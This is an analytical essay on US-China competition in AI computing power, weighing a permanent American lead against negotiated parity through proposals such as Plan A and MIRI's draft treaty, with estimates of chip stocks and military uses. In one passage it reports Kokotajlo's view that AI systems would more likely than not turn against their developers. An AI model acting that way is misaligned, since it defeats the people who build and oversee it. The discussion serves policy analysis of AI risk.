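Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest version of the case. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a company with more compute can try more ideas and improve its methods sooner. As AI systems take over more of the research, this advantage should grow faster. The paper cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

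This hardware advantage has produced a surprisingly small advantage in software. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it says such estimates are uncertain. It attributes the small lead to chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It thinks closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That may be right, but the same facts are also consistent with diminishing returns to compute. If distillation explains much of the small lead, China can stay close with far less compute than the United States, and refusing parity would not by itself keep American models ahead.

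Anthropic also has a commercial stake, since restrictions on China would hold back some of its competitors. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about the company and Chinese open-source models. This stake is a reason to look for independent evidence, which the Atlantic Council's figures provide for the compute gap.

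The paper contains little about fleets. It discusses the Chinese military's use of commercial models to coordinate drones and support cyberattacks, and predicts that a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years." The January 2026 memorandum expresses a similar hope for fast fielding, though shipyards and missile plants do not work that fast.

### A permanent lead and a lead to bargain with

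Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the most influential statement of the case in September 2022. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to the commission that had asked for a two-generation lead in chips 18 months earlier. According to the White House text, he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale," under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and cited this as proof that export controls could degrade an adversary's forces over time.

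Unlike a two-generation lead, which a country can reach, Sullivan's standard has no stopping point, and an agreement on equal national compute totals would plainly violate it. He said that computing was driving military modernization, but he did not base his argument on ships or missiles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the Biden-era controls partly to another belief, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) would gain irreversible dominance. Anyone who believes that would reject parity even if the United States had the larger fleet.

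The Trump administration has kept the aim of staying ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins." On November 20, 2026, just after a summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to maintain their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said the agreement was unrelated to the competition. Ten days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had said the two countries could cooperate on shared risks while still competing for supremacy. Neither he nor Sullivan named a condition under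 which the United States could stop trying to stay ahead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a large lead, but as a step toward an understanding with authoritarian governments. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for strong export controls and a "historic advantage" over China. Amodei (2025) predicted that AI would soon be able to complete tasks such as designing new weapons. By September 2026 he was also asking the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek that understanding.

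According to the account of Amodei's essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A year's lead would allow up to a year of extra safety work before a Chinese developer caught up. With no lead, any unilateral slowdown would put China in front, and Amodei warns that China could then "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

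Bauschard objects that Amodei does not show how a better AI model would lead to military domination, since a country also needs minerals, factories and trained units to make use of drones. The objection does expose a missing step, but it also suggests that the same lead in AI would be worth more to China than to the United States, because China has more factories to mass-produce a good drone design.

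Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage, which would give Washington leverage over AI governance, strategic competition and trade. But leverage works only if the stronger side is prepared to give something up. Washington could bargain with its lead if it would eventually accept a limit on its own compute in exchange for a limit on China's. If it would never accept less than a large advantage, China has little reason to negotiate, and Anthropic's position is in practice the same as Sullivan's. Anthropic does not name parity in compute as a later concession, and in its preferred scenario for 2028 the American lead is still growing.

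It is also unclear when the lead would have served its purpose. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei wrote in January 2025 of transformative AI arriving in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper of May 2026 moved the decisive moment to 2028. Four months later, Amodei spoke of widening America's lead "over the next 3-5 years," as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). These dates do not all refer to the same event, and a delay of a year or two hardly refutes a forecast about such a fast-moving technology. But if the expected end of the dangerous period keeps getting later, a lead meant to last until then could last indefinitely.

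### The security dilemma

An American lead reassures Washington but also alarms Beijing, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. When a state builds up its strength to protect itself, its rival cannot be certain that protection is the only purpose, and the rival's response leaves both less safe. Michael Swaine, a specialist on China's military, describes a small example in War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. In a crisis simulation in the 2010s, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines as a sign of restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

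Intentions are even harder to infer from compute. A carrier's location gives some evidence of intent, but a data center used to design medicines can also be used to design weapons, and nobody can tell which from the number of chips inside. Bauschard warns that Beijing could see a large American lead as "a closing window." He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that raised the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that American efforts to slow China risk conflict and obstruct any global framework for AI safety.

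China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony," as Stan reports, and the state-run *Global Times* dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook," according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Beijing risks little by making such statements, and they do not show that it would go to war over chips. A more practical danger is that China would restrict exports of rare earths, which NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* identifies as one of Beijing's stronger means of retaliation. Manufacturers use these metals in precision-guided missiles and drones, so an American attempt to widen its lead in compute could worsen the missile shortage.

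Supporters of a lead can reply that parity would only shift the fear to Taipei, Tokyo and Washington, which would build up in turn because China would have equal compute and larger forces near Taiwan. Supporters can also deny that China is mainly reacting to the United States. Anthropic notes that Beijing's largest domestic chip programs began years before the export controls, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to overtake American forces. That timing is fairly good evidence that American restraint alone would not end the competition, though it cannot show how much the controls have intensified it.

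Amodei also replies that equality is itself dangerous. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the two countries were neck and neck, "basically nothing" would prevent both from pushing ahead, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. This is a good reason not to let China catch up in an unrestricted race. It is a weaker argument against an agreed limit, which would restrain both countries if each could check that the other was complying.

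The reply justifies some American lead better than it justifies the largest possible one. In the Lanchester illustration, a force outnumbered two to one needs to be somewhat more than four times as good per unit. Each improvement beyond that adds less to its safety and gives Beijing more to fear. The 2026 National Defense Strategy contains both a limited aim and a more open-ended one. Swaine writes in War on the Rocks that the strategy disclaims any wish to dominate or humiliate China and calls for a defense that can deny China victory along the island chain off its coast, but also seeks a "favorable balance of power" across the region. A lead large enough to stop an invasion would be easier to explain to Beijing than one with no upper limit. NDTV reports that Amodei, like Sullivan, asks for a lead "as large as possible." Anthropic gives a specific figure, 12 to 24 months, but it measures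 how far ahead the models are and does not provide a ratio of compute that an agreement could use.

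## Two arguments that parity could be tolerated

A lead of 12 to 24 months is worth having only if the other side needs that long to catch up. In a 2026 piece for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute there, argues that American laboratories can no longer give American forces an exclusive advantage, because others usually reproduce a new idea in AI within months or even weeks. If he is right, much of the military edge has to come from something other than the country's total stock of chips, and an agreement on equal totals might do the Pentagon fairly little harm. A second argument for tolerating parity is that, even if compute matters enormously, a balance both governments had accepted would be safer than a lead one of them was trying to overturn.

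### Ideas that spread in months

Dotterrer contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. Physicists have understood fission for generations, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can block its sale. AI developers, however, publish detailed accounts of their methods, and chips are commercial goods that leak through export controls. He reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about three months, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. His example at the national level is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to chips. In January 2025, it recombined Western techniques into a model that he says rivaled the best American ones.

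When both sides have the same ideas, he expects the advantage to go to whoever uses them first. That requires computing at the front, since a ship or forward base may lose its connection to distant data centers and have to run models on its own hardware. It also requires people who can adapt a general model to a particular military task, a skill they learn inside an organization and a rival cannot copy from a publication. The Army trains officers for this work, but Dotterrer, who was in the first group trained, cites a fellow officer's finding that they then do worse in promotion than the force at large. Finally, the military must quickly turn an available model into a working system, which is the purpose of Hegseth's 30-day rule.

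A national total of compute measures none of this directly. The chips in a destroyer would barely change a count of the compute in a country's data centers, and the count would not include the officers. A supporter of parity could therefore argue that equal totals would leave the United States free to compete for superiority in what decides battles. Dotterrer does not draw that conclusion. He proposes no agreement with China and aims for "durable AI superiority for military applications."

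Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security expects less from technology for a different reason. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he writes that the United States had major leads in stealth and precision weapons but will not have an advantage in drones and AI. He starts from the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, in which American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson similarly concludes that AI seems very good at finding targets for missiles but provided no good way to deal with a strait closed mostly by threats and a few drones and mines.

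An agreement that rules out an American advantage in AI gives up very little if the United States cannot have one anyway. But Scharre is giving a warning, and he thinks the United States can remain the leading military power if it adapts. The Iranian case is better evidence about cheap weapons than about compute. If neither side has better drones, China's larger number of factories would matter more.

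Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more to a country's rise than inventing it first. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it used machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained many more ordinary engineers to run it. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s, but American firms adopted computers in many more sectors. Chinese officials seem to share this view of AI. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, says their goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than to build artificial general intelligence.

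On Ding's theory, two countries with equal compute could still end up with very unequal power, because one might use it far better. But his theory explains productivity over decades, and military strength follows from productivity only slowly. Using AI everywhere also takes a great deal of inference, so a low limit on compute could hold back the process he considers decisive, even if it bound both countries equally. Which country would do better with equal compute is also unclear. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, whereas Dotterrer, following Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks Beijing built its institutions to move civilian technology quickly into military use.

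### Why shared ideas could make chips matter more

Defenders of a lead can answer Dotterrer with his own statement that "the recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen." If everyone has access to the same AI methods, the amount of compute each side has may matter more than before.

He estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so training an equally capable model takes about a third as much compute a year later. Suppose China learns of every improvement immediately but has a fifth as much compute for training as the United States, roughly the ratio of national totals in mid-2025. China could then match a model trained in the United States today in about 18 months, when algorithms would be five times as efficient (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years). With equal compute, there would be no delay. This rough estimate assumes that China adds no chips in the meantime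 and that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training run.

The actual delay is shorter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months, so China must be making up some of the difference by means besides free ideas, perhaps by concentrating its chips or learning from American models.

Dotterrer also expects many military applications to run in the commercial data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though he sees front-line computing as a separate need. He treats any loss of the national advantage as bad news. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers and China has about 400, but he worries about Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and about China adding electricity capacity fifteen times as fast as the United States.

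The first argument has a larger gap. Dotterrer discusses how armed forces adapt models, but a country could also use its compute to invent weapons and sensors. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, and submarines designed to stay hidden into the 2080s might be easy to find. At that pace, even a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of ordinary progress. Nobody has shown that AI can speed up such research tenfold, and sea trials and shipbuilding would still take time. But if it could, a country's total compute would matter a great deal, even if its rival quickly copied the published ideas.

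So the first argument is fairly strong if armed forces mostly run models available to everyone, but weak if they benefit mainly from AI-driven research or from running far more copies than the enemy.

### The danger of a contested lead

The second argument can hold even if compute is important. If a large lead in AI could decide a war, the country that is behind may not wait for that lead to grow. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this claim in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted a two-generation lead in chips.

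"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would sabotage any rival that made a bid for dominance through AI. The state could start with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. Because such AI projects are relatively easy to damage, the paper argues that this threat already restrains the great powers, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation does. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. On this view, an American lead is useful until Beijing sees it as a bid for dominance, and after that it invites attack.

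The three men do not recommend equal compute, and they want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. Someone who accepts their account could still conclude that an agreed limit is better than a constant threat of sabotage. That conclusion is weaker if the threat keeps both sides cautious, because the United States could then keep its lead in chips as long as it did not openly seek dominance.

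Ferguson worries more about Taiwan. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic's model Mythos found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old, and gave Americans at least six months with a capability that China lacked. Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an attack and act first, most obviously by taking control of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips behind the American advantage. China might not have to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over the duties. Ferguson therefore wants a rapid move to "a new détente based on AI arms control."

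His comparison also supports the other side. The Soviet Union built its own bomb during the American nuclear monopoly instead of attacking. Ferguson calls American self-restraint in those years striking, but that restraint is a better argument for using a lead carefully than for giving it up.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed proposal for a negotiated balance. *AI 2040*, the announcement, describes the proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040.

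Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, describes its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s a president decides that the United States cannot safely slow down alone and offers China joint regulation. Beijing accepts partly because it is losing the race and would gain from "an enforced tie." The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Developers publish their training methods. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human minds and use AIs at that level to work out how to make a more powerful system safe.

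In these accounts, the countries are tied in what their AI can do, and none requires them to own equal numbers of chips. Plan A encourages both to keep building compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas.

New American data centers would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada. Each country could destroy its own site if the agreement collapsed, but could not easily defend it. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks of stored chips, in a ratio that reflected the balance of power before the deal. If negotiators based that ratio on 2025 national totals, the United States would return to a lead of about five to one. It would not regain its lead in algorithms, because developers would have published them.

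Plan A thus offers equal capability while the agreement lasts and an American advantage in hardware if it fails. Countries would also use tradable limits on compute to hold their economies to one doubling a year, according to an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Alexander shows why small differences in growth rates matter at such speeds. If one economy grew by 150 percent a year and another by 100 percent, the size of the first relative to the second would increase by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years.

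Some of the plan's supporters would restrict compute more directly. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that limits capability mainly through compute, which would be easier to enforce. One contributor, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thought that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The co-author, though he advocates a deal, is less keen on compute limits that make no allowance for safety research. He gives a ten-year slowdown of that kind a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95 percent for a well-executed Plan A and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are personal guesses about events without precedent.

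Military and intelligence agencies would have to accept Alexander's rule on licensed data centers, which covers all chips, new and existing. His description of it contains no exemption for the armed forces, and hidden military AI is the cheating he fears most. The project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Pentagon might find losing final control over nuclear weapons harder to accept than any limit on chips. Around 2040, once the governments were certain that their AIs were safe, they would give the AIs that control so that a leader could not launch the weapons without good reason.

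The monitoring equipment would also create a problem for intelligence work. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, it would let governments read most of what passes through AI systems. If Chinese auditors could access it, an American agency could hardly use the same data center to analyze secret satellite images.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

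The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, proposed a much stricter agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council.

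The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers could not exceed 10²⁴, and would need approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, about four times the limit. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could do more each year with the same compute. It would enforce the rules with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and countries could go on to disrupt a forbidden project.

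Both countries would face the same limit on the size of a training run, but the draft's main provisions set no quota for each country's total chips, so the United States could keep more chips than China and run more copies of existing models. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." American companies would have to stop at a level that Chinese companies could also reach, and Hegseth's 30-day rule would rarely apply.

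In the paper's summary, the limits depend on how many chips are in one place and what they are used for, so they would presumably apply to military data centers too. The armed forces could probably keep using existing AI, but inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. That would be awkward for a headquarters planning strikes and worse for an intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies would also have a large part in enforcement, since the coalition would rely on them to find hidden chips, and the draft explicitly supports independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance.

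### Objections from defenders of a lead

Washington may refuse such terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A wins China's consent by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions American leaders are least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Replying to another critic, Kokotajlo said that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so if China caught up, Washington would become more interested in one. That is plausible, but it means the United States would be most willing to accept parity when it had little lead left to give up.

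An agreement that fails could also be worse than none. A Plan A co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the countries would then race with all the chips they had added during the slowdown, so dangerous AI could arrive much faster than if they had never slowed down. The data centers in Mongolia and Canada are meant to prevent this, because their owners would destroy them. But the critique *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each government would be putting much of its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. If the American economy depended more on AI than China's did, China might even gain from destroying both sides' data centers.

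Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect a missile launch. But governments deciding whether a rival's AI project had become dangerous would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe has the same problem.

Others object to giving an authoritarian government an equal position at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that if such governments pull ahead in AI, they will gain the tools for repression at home and "military dominance abroad." Anthropic predicts that if Chinese companies catch up, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI. Neither describes a tie that both sides have agreed to and can inspect. Their warnings apply to parity mainly because China might use it as a step toward a lead.

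The case for a negotiated balance depends on how dangerous the race is. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against their developers. He can therefore support a plan that he believes carries roughly a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, even though his team sees only a 5 to 20 percent chance that any version of it will happen. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction justifies a halt. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or fairly easy to control, has much less reason to give up a military advantage to delay it.

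### Restrained advantage

China Books Review's *Before parity*, published the month before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, proposes a middle course called "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation." The United States would keep its lead for now, assume that China will eventually match it, and use the time to set rules that would also protect Americans later. When a new model crossed an agreed threshold, its owner would wait while others fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. China would promise to do the same if one of its models overtook the American ones. Both governments would rule out attacks on civilian infrastructure and keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals.

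Washington could also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese companies. Deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's behavior in cyberspace. These steps would need far less trust than Plan A, and neither military would have to open its data centers to the other.

The proposal acknowledges two serious difficulties. If nuclear history is a guide, Beijing will not negotiate seriously about control until it has comparable capabilities, and the further behind it feels, the more reason it has for sabotage. American restraint in using the lead might reduce China's fear, but the proposal sets no limit on compute and expects the United States to tighten its controls on chips again. China would see tighter controls as a breach of the understanding Trump and Xi reached at Busan in October 2025. It would have to trust American promises of restraint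 while Washington was making it harder for China to catch up.

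## How far computing power turns into military advantage

Beijing's reason to fear an American lead in compute and Washington's reason to keep one both depend on what the chips can do for armed forces. A country can use them to train frontier models, run large numbers of AI agents, simulate and design weapons, or guide ships, aircraft and drones from small onboard computers. An agreement to equalize national compute totals would affect some of these uses far more than others.

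### The gap in 2026

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest count, estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one in national totals. The Atlantic Council's figures for mid-2025 gave about five to one, but the two counts cover different periods, so the difference is weak evidence that the US lead has grown.

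Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centers abroad, many in Southeast Asia. Without them, China would have about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of a world total of 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of its share. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. With the rented chips included, the American lead falls to roughly five to one. But China could easily lose the rented chips in a war, since Washington could press their owners to cut off access.

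Smuggling is another large uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all compute in the country. New production favors the United States even more than the existing stock does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could be making only about 1 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

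### One large cluster

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The paper argues that such totals don't measure what matters. The three-to-one ratio understates the performance gap because about two-fifths of China's chips were H20s and B20s, weakened versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By ChinaTalk's figures, it takes almost seven H20s to equal one H100.

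Harithas thought China could compete even if it was far behind in total computing power, because it needed only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the best American models. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, or roughly 2 percent of the number he expected China to have. He thought China could probably keep up as American clusters grew to several hundred thousand chips, but would fail once a single model required millions, which he expected by about 2030 if the trend continued.

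Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, allows a partial test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents after a new building opened in August 2026. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, that means more than 100,000 Huawei chips, so China has reached the size Harithas had in mind. But Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A training run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for one month would take about 14 months at Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

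Horinger may not be China's largest site, and Chinese developers could link several sites for one training run. But the 7 percent figure implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and matching it would take nearly two-thirds of the 1.8 million in China. The national total has therefore started to limit how large a model China can train, several years before Harithas expected.

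Chinese models have still stayed fairly close. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan put the best of them "several months or more" behind the American ones. He credited more efficient methods in addition to the causes Anthropic names, and he thought distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent. Part of the explanation may be that American companies use much of their compute for things other than developing models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as ChinaTalk finds in all of China, but Epoch AI estimates that about half of that compute went to serving customers. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not belong to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI.

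### How many agents each side can run

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues, contrary to CSIS, that a country's total compute matters more than any one model. When the paper appeared that spring, a Chinese model equal to the best American ones seemed likely within the year, but RAND thought such a match would matter fairly little. Training one good model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, but every copy the country then runs takes additional compute. The number of agents it can run at once is its inference compute divided by the compute each agent needs. RAND estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute and could therefore run about ten times as many "AI employees," who could work on logistics, drug discovery or AI research itself.

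The ratio of ten was higher than RAND's own chart supports. The chart shows the United States with 77 percent of the world's compute and China with 12 percent, a little over six to one. The calculation also assumes that both countries need the same compute for each agent. Chan describes how Chinese developers, short of chips, have worked to reduce that amount. They build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text, and they store those parameters less precisely. If Chinese agents needed half as much compute as American ones, a seven-to-one lead in chips would become a lead of three and a half to one in agents. American companies can use the same published methods, so China's efficiency advantage would probably not last.

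Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also understate China's capacity to run finished models. The unit measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model often spends more time reading from memory, and the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each counted as one H100 instead, the compute inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead in running models would fall below five to one.

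The armed forces use only a tiny fraction of these totals. Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the department's main AI platform had 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents. He also described plans for national computing centers of 100 megawatts or more, which would train models on classified data. With as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's data centers, a 100-megawatt center would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the compute in the United States. In peacetime, money and secure buildings would limit the Pentagon's computing long before the supply of American chips did.

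A government at war could take over commercial data centers, and the country's total computing power would then limit how many AI agents it could run. But additional agents would help only if there were useful work for them to do. If the enemy has only fifty destroyers, seven times as many agents searching satellite images cannot find more than fifty.

CSIS and RAND give different answers partly because CSIS is concerned with how good China's best model is, and RAND with how many copies each country can run. Since 2025, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite China's much smaller clusters. This supports RAND on one point, that much of any lasting advantage from the larger American total of computing power probably comes from running models at scale. Equal national totals would remove that advantage and would also let China build a cluster as large as any in the United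 States.

### Simulation and weapons design

Weapons designers have used computers since the 1940s, and their country's total computing power rarely limits them, because a government can give its most important laboratories whatever computing they need. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a July 2024 request by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A machine with 100,000 processor cores would finish that work in only about four days.

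H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of computing power for this kind of work. They compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for much AI. Simulations of explosions or airflow usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and some AI chips are slow at it. Designers have also managed with very little computing, since the United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs using machines far weaker than a modern phone.

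The national total could matter much more if AI agents did the research themselves, trying thousands of designs in simulation and learning from the results. The tenfold speedup in submarine detection progress that OpenAI imagined would require this. The time a country would gain depends on the share of a weapons program's time spent on computation. If that share is p, and extra compute makes the computation s times as fast, the program takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. If computation takes up half of a ten-year program, a tenfold speedup in computation shortens the program to five and a half years. Infinite compute would shorten it only to five, because engineers would still have to build and test the weapon.

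### Small chips at the front

Drones that recognize their own targets need very little of a country's compute. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the Russian Lancet, a drone that circles over the battlefield and then dives into its target. Each costs $30,000 to $35,000, and observers had documented about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Despite sanctions, Russia guided the Lancet with smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small computers made for robots. If each module had, for illustration, a hundredth of the performance of an H100, 100,000 Lancets would contain the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or less than 0.1 percent of the compute in China.

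Ruzic argues that shortages made Russian weapons deadlier by forcing engineers to build them cheaply and improve them within weeks. His evidence supports the value of low cost and fast improvement, but not the idea that the chip shortage helped, since Russia might have done better still with more chips. The 77.7 percent hit rate he cites is a Russian claim. Still, the case shows that a country with almost no advanced chip industry can field large numbers of weapons with machine vision.

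Bresnick (2026) makes much the same distinction in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writing that several uses of computer vision do not need advanced chips, but that combining data from many sensors and running language models do. A ship that had to do these things without a link to shore would need much more than a Jetson. Stanley's plans include "data centers in a box" of up to one megawatt for ships, trucks and remote bases. Equipping a hundred ships with the largest size would take about as much compute as one of the Pentagon's planned 100-megawatt centers, which is still a tiny part of the American total. A country would usually reach the limit of how many drones and ships it can build before it ran short of compute for them.

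### What the Chinese military has asked for

The most detailed public evidence on how the PLA wants to use AI comes from its own requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected the requests from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large share of them by hand, checking the translations against the Chinese text. Their definition of "AI-related" includes virtual reality and data storage, so 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons projects.

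Many of the PLA's requests target American strengths. It wanted software to pick out objects in sonar recordings, models of ocean temperature to help interpret sonar, and the computing to run them. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was particularly interested in AI that helps commanders make decisions, which it sees as a way to compensate for weaknesses among its officers.

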